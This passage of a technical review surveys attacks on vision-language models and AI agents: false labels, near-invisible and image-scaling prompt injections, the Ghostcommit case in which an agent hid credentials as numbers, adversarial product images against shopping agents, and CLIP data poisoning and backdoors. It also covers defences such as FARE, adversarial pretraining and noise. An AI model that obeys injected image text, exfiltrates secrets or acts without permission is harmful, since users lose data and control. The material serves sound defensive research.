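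In the study's bleeding tests, the text was a false finding, such as "No bleeding detected", rather than a command. A model that ignores every command in an image could still rely on a false label, especially in surgery, where equipment often displays useful information on the screen. False reports of bleeding also caused errors, reducing Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on ten clips without bleeding from 70% to 3%.

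Asking the models to reason through the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before answering had mixed results. With the false text on screen, it raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. Each figure comes from only ten clips, so the differences could be due to chance.

### Text that the user doesn't see

An attacker usually wants the assistant to read the instruction and the user to miss it. The simplest way is faint lettering, because an image file records small colour differences that people don't notice on a screen. Clusmann and colleagues found that faint text worked about as well as bold text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, though much less well on the two Claude models.

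The security company DeepKeep reported in 2026 that near-invisible text still worked on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that slanting the text also got it past scanners that look for writing in images, while the models could still read it. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page and the model added a login system with an administrator account for the attacker. Davison's report shows that the attack is possible but doesn't give success rates.

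Another method exploits the way software shrinks large images before the model receives them. Each pixel $y$ in the small image is a weighted sum of pixels $x_k$ in the large one:

$$y = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

If a program shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, each new pixel replaces a block of 16. If all 16 count equally, the small image looks much like the original seen from a distance. But some shrinking methods give a few pixels most of the weight, and the simplest keeps one pixel and ignores the other 15. If that pixel is bright and the rest are dark, a person looking at the original sees a dark patch, while the model gets a bright pixel. Across a whole image, such pixels can form words that appear only after shrinking.

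Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks of this kind on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface and Google Assistant, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking image to Gemini's command-line tool. Text hidden in the image made the tool email the user's calendar data to the attacker through Zapier, a service that connects apps. The tool did not ask the user for permission, because the default configuration for Zapier approved every action automatically.

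The attacker has to know how a product shrinks images, since a pattern made for one method may fail with another. The Trail of Bits researchers identified each product's method by giving it test images such as checkerboards and concentric circles.

In a July 2026 case called Ghostcommit, the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City put instructions in a PNG file and submitted it to a code repository, along with a text file that directed AI coding agents to the image. The group didn't need to disguise the instructions because nobody opened the image during review. In *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents*, Cyber Security News reports that automated reviewers caught the same instructions in plain text. But one of them, CodeRabbit, skips images by default.

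The instructions took effect later, when a developer asked a coding agent for some ordinary new software. *Загрузил PNG с котиком, потерял все пароли проекта* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent opened the image and copied the project's secret credentials into the new code as a list of 311 whole numbers. The code did what the developer asked for, and standard tools for finding leaked passwords don't look for lists of numbers. If the developer published the code, the attacker could turn the numbers back into text.

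The ASSET group also examined 6,480 proposed changes to 300 active open-source projects. Of the accepted changes, 73% had no substantive review by a person or a program. An attacker would still have to get a change accepted, but often nobody would look at it closely.

### Assistants that buy, click or send

A malicious image can make a chat assistant give a bad answer, which the user may notice, but an agent can act on the image before the user sees anything. Attackers can use altered pixels as well as written text to affect what an agent does.

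*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) describes a test shop in which an agent received screenshots and chose what to click. For example, the user might ask for a sweater, and the attacker would alter the photo of another product to make the agent buy it instead. The agents used LLaVA-1.5-7B or Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows how often they bought the right item in 630 trials per condition, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. BIM is a version of PGD that starts from the unaltered image.

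| Attack | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| BIM | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP encoders only | 33.1% | 84.5% |

Paredes La Torre reports attack success rates of 52.6% to 66.9% for LLaVA and 6.5% to 15.5% for Qwen. These are 100% minus the figures in the table, so they include mistakes the agents also made without an attack. The attacks lowered correct purchases by 43 to 57 percentage points for LLaVA and 5 to 14 for Qwen. Some of the wrong purchases may also have been of products the attacker wasn't promoting.

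The study concludes that Qwen is much more robust, but the attacks on it were probably weak. BIM and PGD used Qwen's weights, yet did less damage than an attack that used only CLIP encoders. A strong white-box attack should do at least as well as one that lacks the weights. Zini and colleagues' untargeted attack on Qwen2.5-VL's encoder also succeeded nearly every time, at a smaller budget. LLaVA's poor result with the CLIP attack is easier to explain, since LLaVA uses one of the four CLIP encoders in that attack.

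Images made with CLIP don't reliably control newer agents. Paredes La Torre cites attacks by Wu and colleagues (2025) that succeeded up to 75% of the time on web agents built on GPT-4V, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3. But *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026) tested agents built on newer open models, such as Qwen3-VL-8B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and found that product images aligned with a prompt through CLIP had no more effect than unaltered ones. Making an agent choose a product is harder than changing a description, because the product image is only one part of the screen and the agent has to prefer it to the alternatives.

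High success rates in other studies may also overstate how much control an attacker has. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, argue that the rates of 60% to 80% often reported for universal image attacks combine cases where the altered image only changed the model's output with cases where the model produced what the attacker wanted. A shopping agent that gets confused and buys nothing does less harm than one that spends the user's money on the attacker's product.

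Sometimes an attacker can alter only a patch, a small area of what the agent sees, such as a sticker. Paredes La Torre cites a 2024 experiment by Wang, Han and colleagues in which a small patch in a robot's camera view reduced the robot's task success rate to zero. As with the confused shopping agent, making a robot fail is easier than making it do something specific.

### Previews, permissions and confirmations

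To prevent scaling attacks, Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. If a product has to change an image, it should show the user the version the model will receive. Vertex AI Studio, one of the Google products tested, displayed the full-size original, so the user couldn't have spotted the hidden text. But a preview only helps if somebody looks at it, and a web-browsing agent may open hundreds of images on its own.

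A more dependable approach is to restrict what the agent can do after it has read a malicious instruction. Trail of Bits advises that text in an image should never trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. That would have given the user in the calendar demonstration a chance to stop the email. A developer can also withhold permissions that a task doesn't require. For example, an agent that can't open the credentials file can't copy its contents into code.

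Asking users to confirm an action is less useful when the harmful part is hard to see. In the Ghostcommit case, a developer could inspect the new code, find that it worked and approve it without realising that the numbers were passwords. Frequent approval requests also slow people down, and developers are replacing some of these requests with automated checks. Since mid-August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has defaulted to Auto Mode, in which a safety classifier decides which actions to allow.

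The published figures for Auto Mode cover prompt injection in general, not images specifically. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 72 attack scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in ten attempts each. But in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported success rates of 60% to 80% in a small test of an attack through a web page. Anthropic responded that the behaviour was as designed, according to *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026). Both results can be true, because an attack designed for a particular system can exploit weaknesses that a fixed set of scenarios misses.

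The software around a model can matter as much as the model. According to Antipov, two coding tools, Cursor and Antigravity, leaked the credentials in the ASSET group's tests when running Claude Sonnet, Gemini or GPT-5.5, while Claude Code refused with the same models. The group also built a reviewer that reads images as well as code. On 80 new proposed changes, it missed one attack but caught every attack that hid instructions in an image, and it raised no false alarms on 30 harmless changes. Attackers who know how the reviewer works might evade it more often.

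Developers can also train models to treat text in images as data, so that the model reports an instruction without following it. The model still has to read the text, because people use assistants to read receipts, signs and screenshots. Instead of retraining, Clusmann and colleagues added a prompt that told the model to behave ethically. This reduced the success rate of injections on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but didn't significantly help the other three models. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer didn't help those three either.

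None of this protects much against false labels, since an assistant can accept "No bleeding detected" without following an instruction or taking an action. One partial remedy is to mention the writing in the question. The user can ask CLIP whether an image matches "a photo of a dog with cat written on it" instead of "a photo of a dog". Qraitem and colleagues extended this to logos by having a model describe them first, and to LLaVA by asking it to describe any text or logos in its answer. The attacks succeeded up to 15% less often, and the defense helped least against logos without text.

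## Defending against altered images

An adversarial image works because a small change in its pixels causes a large change in the vectors that the encoder produces. A developer can retrain the encoder so that small pixel changes barely affect those vectors, or process each incoming image to try to disrupt the attack. Retraining protects better, but its strongest version takes a lot of computing power. Processing images takes almost none, but it works mainly against attackers who don't expect it.

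### Training on attacked images

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training. At each step, the training program attacks the current model and then updates the weights so that the model handles the attacked image correctly. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues published in 2023, does this to CLIP's image encoder. It uses the labelled photos in ImageNet and writes a caption $t_k$ for each of the 1,000 categories. If $\phi$ is the image encoder, $\psi$ the text encoder and $y$ the correct category, the loss for an image $z$ is

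$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi, z, y) = -\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

and training looks for the encoder with the smallest worst-case loss:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L_{\text{TeCoA}}(\phi, z, y_i)$$

The maximum is an attack on photo $x_i$, which the program approximates with a few steps of PGD.

Schlarmann and colleagues find two faults in TeCoA. The first is that its loss uses only ImageNet's 1,000 captions, so training can distort how CLIP represents differences those captions don't capture. On Stanford Cars, a test of recognising car models, TeCoA training at 4/255 lowers CLIP's accuracy on unaltered photos from 77.9% to 37.9%.

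The second fault is that the cosine ignores a vector's length. Training could double the length of one image's vector and halve another's without changing the loss. This wouldn't affect zero-shot classification, which uses the same cosine, but LLaVA passes the vectors to its projector without normalizing them. The projector would then receive inputs unlike any it was trained to convert.

### Teaching a new encoder to copy CLIP

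Schlarmann and colleagues' own method, FARE, needs no captions or labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and trains the new one to minimise

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{z}\;\big\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)-\phi(z)\big\|^2$$

Here $z$ can be any image within the budget of the photo $x$. The attack searches for the image whose new vector is farthest from the original CLIP's vector for the clean photo. Training then reduces the distance between these two vectors.

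The clean photo $x$ is one of the permitted images $z$, so the new encoder's vector for it is at most $\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$ from the original CLIP encoder's. By the triangle inequality, an attack can move the new encoder's vector by at most $2\sqrt{L_{\text{FARE}}}$. When the loss is small, the new encoder therefore produces nearly the same vectors as CLIP for clean photos, and altering a photo barely changes its vector. LLaVA's projector and language model still receive the kind of vectors they were trained on, so a developer can replace the encoder without retraining either of them.

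Zero-shot classification survives too. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine between an image and any caption $t$ changes by no more than

$$\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}$$

The photo from the first section has a cosine of 0.28 with the dog caption and 0.22 with the bread caption. The dog caption is certain to keep the higher cosine if neither value changes by as much as 0.03, half the gap between them. If the photo's vector has length 10, keeping the altered photo's vector within 0.15 of the original guarantees this.

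FARE takes little compute compared with CLIP's original training. Schlarmann and colleagues train for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps per image, which comes to roughly 28 million passes through the network. CLIP's original training ran for 32 epochs on 400 million images, or 12.8 billion passes, so FARE adds about 0.2%.

### How much FARE protects

The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores with each of four encoders, on clean images and on images attacked by the APGD ensemble at 4/255. The number after each method's name is the perturbation budget used in training.

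| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 20.7% | 9.3% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 31.9% | 9.1% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 27.6% | 10.9% |

With the stronger version of FARE, LLaVA's caption score is 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack. That is a big improvement on the score of 3.1 under attack without FARE, but the attack still removes more than half of the score. Training at 2/255 reduces the clean-image score less but also gives less protection.

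FARE does better against attacks meant to make the model produce an exact sentence. The targeted attack that succeeded in all 150 attempts on ordinary LLaVA, at both 2/255 and 4/255, failed every time on LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder. But a failed attack can still make the answer worse. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA's captions with FARE scored an average of 80.4 under such attacks at 4/255 and 57.9 at 8/255, compared with 106.8 on clean images.

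Reports differ on how often the attack succeeds at larger budgets. Wang and colleagues got the target sentence out of the FARE version in 1.7% of attempts at 8/255 and 65% at 16/255. Malik and colleagues found the attack largely successful already at 8/255, but they ran it for 10,000 steps instead of 5,000 and used a FARE encoder they had retrained for larger images. Extra steps made a large difference to targeted attacks on ordinary LLaVA at 2/255, so it is safer to plan around the more pessimistic result.

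### Why staying close to CLIP limits robustness

FARE trains the new encoder to copy CLIP and to ignore faint changes, but these aims conflict wherever CLIP's output depends on faint detail. Suppose two photos differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every colour value, but CLIP gives them vectors a distance $D$ apart. The image halfway between them differs from each by at most $\varepsilon$, which is within the attacker's limit. The new encoder's vector for that image must be at least $D/2$ from one of CLIP's two vectors, so FARE's loss is at least $D^2/4$ for one of the photos, however long the encoder is trained. Real training photos are rarely so similar, but the same conflict arises whenever CLIP relies on a pattern faint enough for an attacker to add or erase.

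Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust-LLaVA* that FARE's short training leaves little opportunity to learn more robust visual features. FARE stops after two passes through ImageNet to avoid damaging what CLIP learned in its original training.

Several groups have tried to improve on FARE while still training only the encoder. Like FARE, Sim-CLIP (2024) keeps the new encoder close to the original and needs no labels. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFT, which keeps FARE's squared distance but adds a second loss. This loss pulls the attacked image towards its own descriptive caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. A full caption contains much more detail than a category name, so DAFT should be less prone to TeCoA's first fault.

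*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that developers use to align language models with human preferences. It connects the encoder to a small language model with 450 million parameters, which describes each photo before and after an attack. Training then makes the description of the clean photo more probable and the description of the attacked photo less probable. A second loss rewards the correct description when the image is under attack. Developers can then move the trained encoder to a larger assistant. When Malik and colleagues compared AdPO with FARE, AdPO did somewhat better on clean and attacked images, but the APGD ensemble still did similar damage to encoders trained with either method.

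### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues went further and trained a new CLIP, called ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the beginning. If $L$ is CLIP's contrastive loss for a batch of images $x$ and captions $y$, they solve

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; L(x+\delta,\; y)$$

During training, the attack alters images to try to make them match the wrong captions, and the encoder learns to match them correctly anyway. ΔCLIP isn't trained to match the features of OpenAI's CLIP, so it can learn different ones. A developer who wants to use it in LLaVA therefore has to retrain the projector and language model.

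The training used about 5.8 billion image samples, more than 2,000 times as many as FARE. To reduce computation, most of it used images of 112 × 112 pixels and only two attack steps, and later training used larger images and more steps. It still took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a cluster of Google's specialised processors.

Wang and colleagues then added adversarial instruction tuning. This method alters the images in LLaVA's instruction examples to make the assistant predict the wrong next token, and trains it to predict the right one. The training took about a day and a half on 32 graphics processors.

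Under attacks of strength 8/255, LLaVA's COCO caption score was 2.6 with ordinary CLIP, 30.4 with FARE, 76.4 with ΔCLIP, and 81.3 with ΔCLIP plus the stronger version of adversarial instruction tuning. That tuning raised VQAv2 accuracy under attack from 41.1% to 52.4% but lowered the caption score on unaltered images from 120.1 to 108.6, so a developer who cares mainly about ordinary use might skip it. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the CLIP and FARE encoders in this test and receives larger images, which probably accounts for some of its lead.

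Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison in June 2026. Their main adversarially pretrained encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as LLaVA's CLIP, and they trained a new LLaVA with each encoder, including FARE. The table shows averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The attacks used the APGD ensemble at 8/255.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
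|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial pretraining on images with captions accounts for most of the gain, raising the captioning score on attacked images from FARE's 13.0 to 41.6. Adversarial instruction tuning adds only two points for captioning and about four for question answering.

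Malik and colleagues attribute the low scores of FARE and Sim-CLIP to their closeness to CLIP. But AdvXLCLIP-L also trained on far more images, so its lead doesn't show that closeness to CLIP is the cause. ViT-B/16, which has no tie to CLIP and trained only on ImageNet, did worse than FARE. Its smaller size may explain some of the difference, but the result suggests that dropping the requirement to copy CLIP helps only if the encoder has enough varied data to learn from.

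### When adversarial training backfires

Adversarial instruction tuning takes much less compute than training a new encoder, but it made LLaVA worse when Malik and colleagues tried it with the ordinary CLIP. LLaVA's average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and its accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, while its scores under the ensemble attack stayed close to zero. Wang and colleagues report that their attempt produced a completely broken model.

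The likely reason is that an attack on ordinary CLIP changes the image vectors so much that they no longer represent what the photo shows. Malik and colleagues trained only the projector and language model, which can't recover the lost information. Training on such vectors mostly makes them rely less on images.

Malik and colleagues' model resisted attacks better when they froze its robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, during adversarial instruction tuning. Its average caption score under attack was 43.5 with the encoder frozen, compared with 35.1 when they trained the encoder too. The instruction data is tiny next to the pretraining data, and further training on it seems to reduce the encoder's robustness. Wang and colleagues did train their encoder, but at a twentieth of the normal learning rate.

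### Effects on jailbreaks and toxic output

An encoder trained to resist misleading image changes should also resist images that weaken refusals, even though its training involves no harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this with Qi and colleagues' attack and 40 harmful requests. When the attack could change pixel values by up to 16/255, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP complied with 24 requests, up from 12 with an unaltered image. With the robust encoder FARE, it complied with 15, up from 13. At 64/255, it complied with 36 using ordinary CLIP and 23 using FARE. FARE removed most of the attack's added effect at the smaller limit, but it didn't reduce compliance with requests that LLaVA would have answered anyway.

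Malik and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text and counted the toxic answers.

| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 196 | 252 | 261 |

FARE halved toxic answers at a perturbation budget of 16/255, but at 128/255, a realistic budget for jailbreaks, it produced more of them than ordinary CLIP. The adversarially pretrained encoder was much more robust.

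The defences are probably somewhat weaker than these counts suggest. The count for ordinary CLIP fell from 573 to 503 when the budget rose, so the search must have missed stronger images. Schlarmann and colleagues also warn that their test may overestimate robustness, since researchers are still improving jailbreak attacks.

### What robust encoders lose

Reading small text often depends on fine detail, which adversarial training teaches an encoder to rely on less. In Malik and colleagues' tests on clean TextVQA images, LLaVA's accuracy was 42.9% with CLIP, 31.0% with FARE and 24.9% with Sim-CLIP. With AdvXLCLIP-L it was 39.0%, falling to 36.3% after adversarial instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues measured an even smaller loss for ΔCLIP, which scored 45.1% against 46.1% for a CLIP encoder with the same image size. The methods that take more compute to train therefore had only a modest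 loss, while FARE and Sim-CLIP had a serious one.

Giving LLaVA two encoders, one robust and one ordinary, can recover some of the lost detail, but it leaves the model vulnerable because an attacker only needs to disturb the weaker encoder. When Malik and colleagues paired CLIP with AdvXL-G, a robust encoder that handles text in images poorly, accuracy on TextVQA rose from 24.3% to 46.2%. But under a single run of APGD at 4/255, the COCO score fell from 93.2 to 18.1, not much better than the 12.4 for CLIP alone.

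Robust encoders also perform poorly in some ordinary conditions. Malik and colleagues added simulated fog to COCO photos. From the mildest fog to the thickest, LLaVA's caption score dropped by 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L. When they reduced the contrast instead, the drops were 31%, 94% and 95%. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring colour values, perhaps until real edges look as faint as the patterns the encoder has learned to ignore. For an assistant that monitors a road or a building site, fog may well be a more common problem than an attacker.

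FARE also makes LLaVA more likely to report objects that aren't there. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture, LLaVA's F1 score was 86.4 with CLIP, 77.1 with FARE and 83.4 with AdvXLCLIP-L.

### Adding noise to the image

A developer who lacks the resources for these defenses can add random noise to each image before the encoder receives it. In the simplified linear model from the section on white-box attacks, this would be useless because random noise shifts the score far too little to undo an attack.

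However, adding noise to images works surprisingly well on real assistants. Malik and colleagues added noise to attacked images given to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder. LLaVA's scores on these images rose from near zero to about the level of assistants with robust encoders, and its scores on clean images hardly changed.

To find out why, they compared the projected vectors for attacked images with those for the clean originals. Strong noise raised the average cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. It also moved the vectors of attacked images much farther than those of clean ones. An attacked image seems to sit in a narrow region where the pixel changes have their intended combined effect, and random noise tends to move it out of that region, often back towards the original meaning. With the robust encoder, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, so adding noise could improve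 it only slightly.

An attacker who knows about the noise can prepare for it by maximising the average loss over many noisy copies:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} L(x+\delta+\eta_k)$$

where each $\eta_k$ is a fresh sample of noise. This should favour changes that work across a wider region. Malik and colleagues built such averaging into the APGD ensemble, with noise covering the range that the defender would use, and the defence still restored much of LLaVA's accuracy.

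Malik and colleagues say the benefits of noise don't extend to fully adaptive white-box attackers, who can design the whole attack around the defence. An attacker who averages over more noise samples estimates the gradient more accurately, and one who takes more steps may find adversarial images that a shorter search would miss.

Adding noise is most useful against existing altered images whose maker expected an unprotected assistant. Rewording the prompt barely helped LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, but it gave assistants with robust encoders some extra protection in Malik and colleagues' tests.

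### Filters, and attacks that survive them

Other defences try to detect or clean up altered images. Some use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to redraw the image without the attacker's changes. Liu and colleagues, who developed AdPO, point out that this can alter legitimate content, and that separate detectors add delay and sometimes block harmless images.

Attacks on commercial assistants can survive filtering. Jia and colleagues put images from their IAU-FOA attack through six kinds of filtering, and the attack still succeeded in 59% to 80% of cases. Adding noise has worked as a defense against very different attacks, so the two results may not conflict.

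APGD, as Malik and colleagues used it, tunes every pixel for one known assistant. It lacks the averaging step, so its search doesn't penalise patterns that would fail after a slight disturbance. IAU-FOA repeatedly crops and recolours the image during its search, which eliminates patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The patterns that remain are also more likely to survive a filter, even though the attacker doesn't know which one the defender will choose.

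IAU-FOA also normally uses a budget of 16/255, twice that in Malik and colleagues' noise tests, so more of the pattern can remain after filtering. Malik and colleagues measured success by how well LLaVA's answer fitted the original photo, whereas Jia and colleagues measured it by whether the assistant's description resembled the attacker's chosen picture. A description that mixes the two images could count as partly repaired in one study and as a successful attack in the other.

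A developer who tests a filter only on ordinary PGD images will overestimate how well it works. A proper test also uses images from the latest transfer attacks and from an attacker who knows about the filter and searches for alterations that both fool the model and pass the filter.

### Robust encoders in the attacker's hands

Schlarmann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and others publish their robust encoders for developers to use, but attackers can also download them and use them as surrogates. Mei and colleagues found that a more robust encoder makes an assistant harder to attack, but that images altered to fool such an encoder transfer better to other assistants.

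The reason may be that a robust encoder lacks subtle quirks an attacker could exploit. To change its output, the attacker has to add something that resembles the target, which other models may also recognise. In Wang and colleagues' targeted attacks at 16/255, images made against their most robust assistants seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing. The result resembled a typographic attack, although the search had not been set up to produce letters. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on images with misleading text might make the assistants even more robust.

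Malik and colleagues ran transfer tests that support Mei and colleagues' finding for FARE but not for every robust encoder. They made untargeted adversarial images on LLaVA with one encoder and gave them to LLaVA with another. The table shows COCO scores at 8/255.

| Encoder used to make the images | LLaVA with CLIP | LLaVA with FARE | LLaVA with AdvXL-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 |
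| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 |

Adversarial images made using CLIP barely affected the FARE version, but those made using FARE seriously damaged the CLIP version. Images made using AdvXL-H, an adversarially pretrained encoder unrelated to CLIP, did much less damage to the CLIP version. FARE was trained to copy CLIP, so a change large enough to fool FARE probably alters features that the two share. A good surrogate may therefore need to resemble the target as well as be robust.

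Publishing FARE adds little danger for assistants that use ordinary CLIP, since attackers can already download CLIP and do more damage with it. The greater concern is that attackers could use FARE as a better surrogate for secret encoders whose weights they don't have. Malik and colleagues tested only versions of LLaVA, so their results don't show how much FARE would help attackers against GPT or Claude. Before releasing a robust encoder, its developers could measure how well attack images made with it transfer to various other assistants, including commercial ones, and publish the results with the weights. Companies with closed models could then add the encoder to their own attack tests.

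## Poisoning the image-caption pairs that train CLIP

An attacker can also corrupt the encoder itself by planting false image–caption pairs in its web training data. Nobody checks the hundreds of millions of pairs by hand. In small versions of CLIP, three false pairs are sometimes enough to make the model misclassify a chosen image. It's much less certain how many an attacker would need to corrupt a full-sized encoder, or whether this would affect an assistant built on it.

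### One photo with many false captions

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to poison a model that learns from images and captions together. Suppose an attacker wants CLIP to classify one photo, perhaps of a shop front, as a basketball. The attacker searches public captions for the word "basketball", pairs the photo with each one, and puts the pairs where a crawler will collect them. Some of the captions will be unsuitable, such as one about a hoop with no net, but most will work. If the dataset's makers delete duplicates, the attacker can add faint noise to each copy of the photo and change a few words in the captions without weakening the attack.

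The captions in the poisoned pairs have to vary because CLIP has both an image encoder and a text encoder. An ordinary classifier can fit a wrongly labelled photo only by changing how it represents the photo, but CLIP can also fit a false pair by changing how it represents the caption. Poisoning that changed only the text encoder would not affect LLaVA, which does not use it.

The contrastive loss from the first section shows why variety helps. In the half of the loss that compares image $i$ with every caption in the batch, a training step pushes the image's vector in the direction

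$$w_i - \sum_j p_{ij}\, w_j$$

where $w_j$ is the vector of caption $j$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model currently gives to caption $j$ for this image. The image moves towards its own caption and away from the captions it resembled before. If the shop front appears with 30 basketball captions, it gets 30 pushes in each pass through the data, all towards the same region, while each caption gets only one push towards the shop front. The captions also accompany real basketball photos elsewhere in the data, and moving them would spoil those matches. (This is a simplification, because the encoders don't store a separate vector for each input.) Carlini and Terzis expected training to take the easier route and move the photo.

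They tested this with an open-source copy of CLIP whose image encoder was a ResNet-50, an older and smaller kind of network than LLaVA's. They trained it on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million pairs, and on a 15-million-pair part of the Flickr collection YFCC. They chose the photos and the false categories at random and measured success over 32 trained models.

When choosing among 1,000 categories, CLIP put the target photo in the attacker's category 40% of the time if three of its 3 million training pairs were poisoned, and 20% of the time if 15 of 15 million were. The poisoned models were not measurably less accurate on other images, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the attack.

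### From one photo to a backdoor

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds the same small patch to many different photos and pairs them with captions for a false category. The photos have little in common except the patch, so the encoder learns to associate the patch with the captions. After training, the attacker can add the patch to any photo to make the encoder match that photo with the false category.

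Carlini and Terzis used a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard as the backdoor trigger, which covers about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. With 300 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the backdoor worked half the time. Training 32 models at each of three poison rates took about 10,000 hours of processor time.

Carlini and Terzis needed a measure that took less compute for further experiments, so they compared the vectors of different photos that carried the patch. In a model trained with 300 poisoned pairs, two such photos had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for two ordinary photos. They scored each model by this difference in standard deviations, about five in this case, and averaged the score over eight models per setting.

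A 2 × 2 pixel patch didn't work, but a 4 × 4 patch did, and enlarging it beyond 16 × 16 brought no clear benefit. The best position for the patch depended on how many pairs the attacker controlled. With 75 pairs, a patch always in the same corner scored 2.5, while one in random positions scored almost zero. With more than about 300 pairs, random positions worked far better, and the backdoor then responded to the patch anywhere in the image.

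Larger models were easier to poison. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. One with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and one with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. This trend is discouraging for LLaVA's users because its encoder is much larger than any of these networks.

### How many pairs a full-sized training set would need

One simple way to scale these results up to the 400 million pairs used to train OpenAI's CLIP is to assume that the attacker needs the same share of the data, and another is to assume the same number of pairs.

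| Attack | Result with 3 million pairs | Needed in 400 million, same share | Needed in 400 million, same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen photo | 3 pairs, 40% success | 400 | 3 |
| Backdoor patch | 300 pairs, 50% success | 40,000 | 300 |

The two answers differ by a factor of 133. To test which is closer, Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million pairs. The backdoor was about equally strong throughout, so the attack seems to need a fixed number of poisoned pairs rather than a fixed fraction of the dataset.

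But with 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed strong in datasets of up to 1 million pairs (a poison rate of 0.0075%) and weakened at 2 million (0.00375%) and 3 million. With 300 poisoned pairs, the poison rate would fall to those levels only in datasets of 4 million and 8 million pairs, and the largest in the experiment had 3 million. The steady results with 300 pairs would therefore be expected under either assumption.

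The attacks on single photos also don't settle whether the number of poisoned pairs or their share of the dataset matters more. Fifteen pairs in 15 million worked half as often as three in 3 million, although the share was the same and the number was five times as large. The two datasets differ in other ways, and with 32 models the gap could be due to chance. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough across a wide range of model and dataset sizes, but contrastive training may behave differently.

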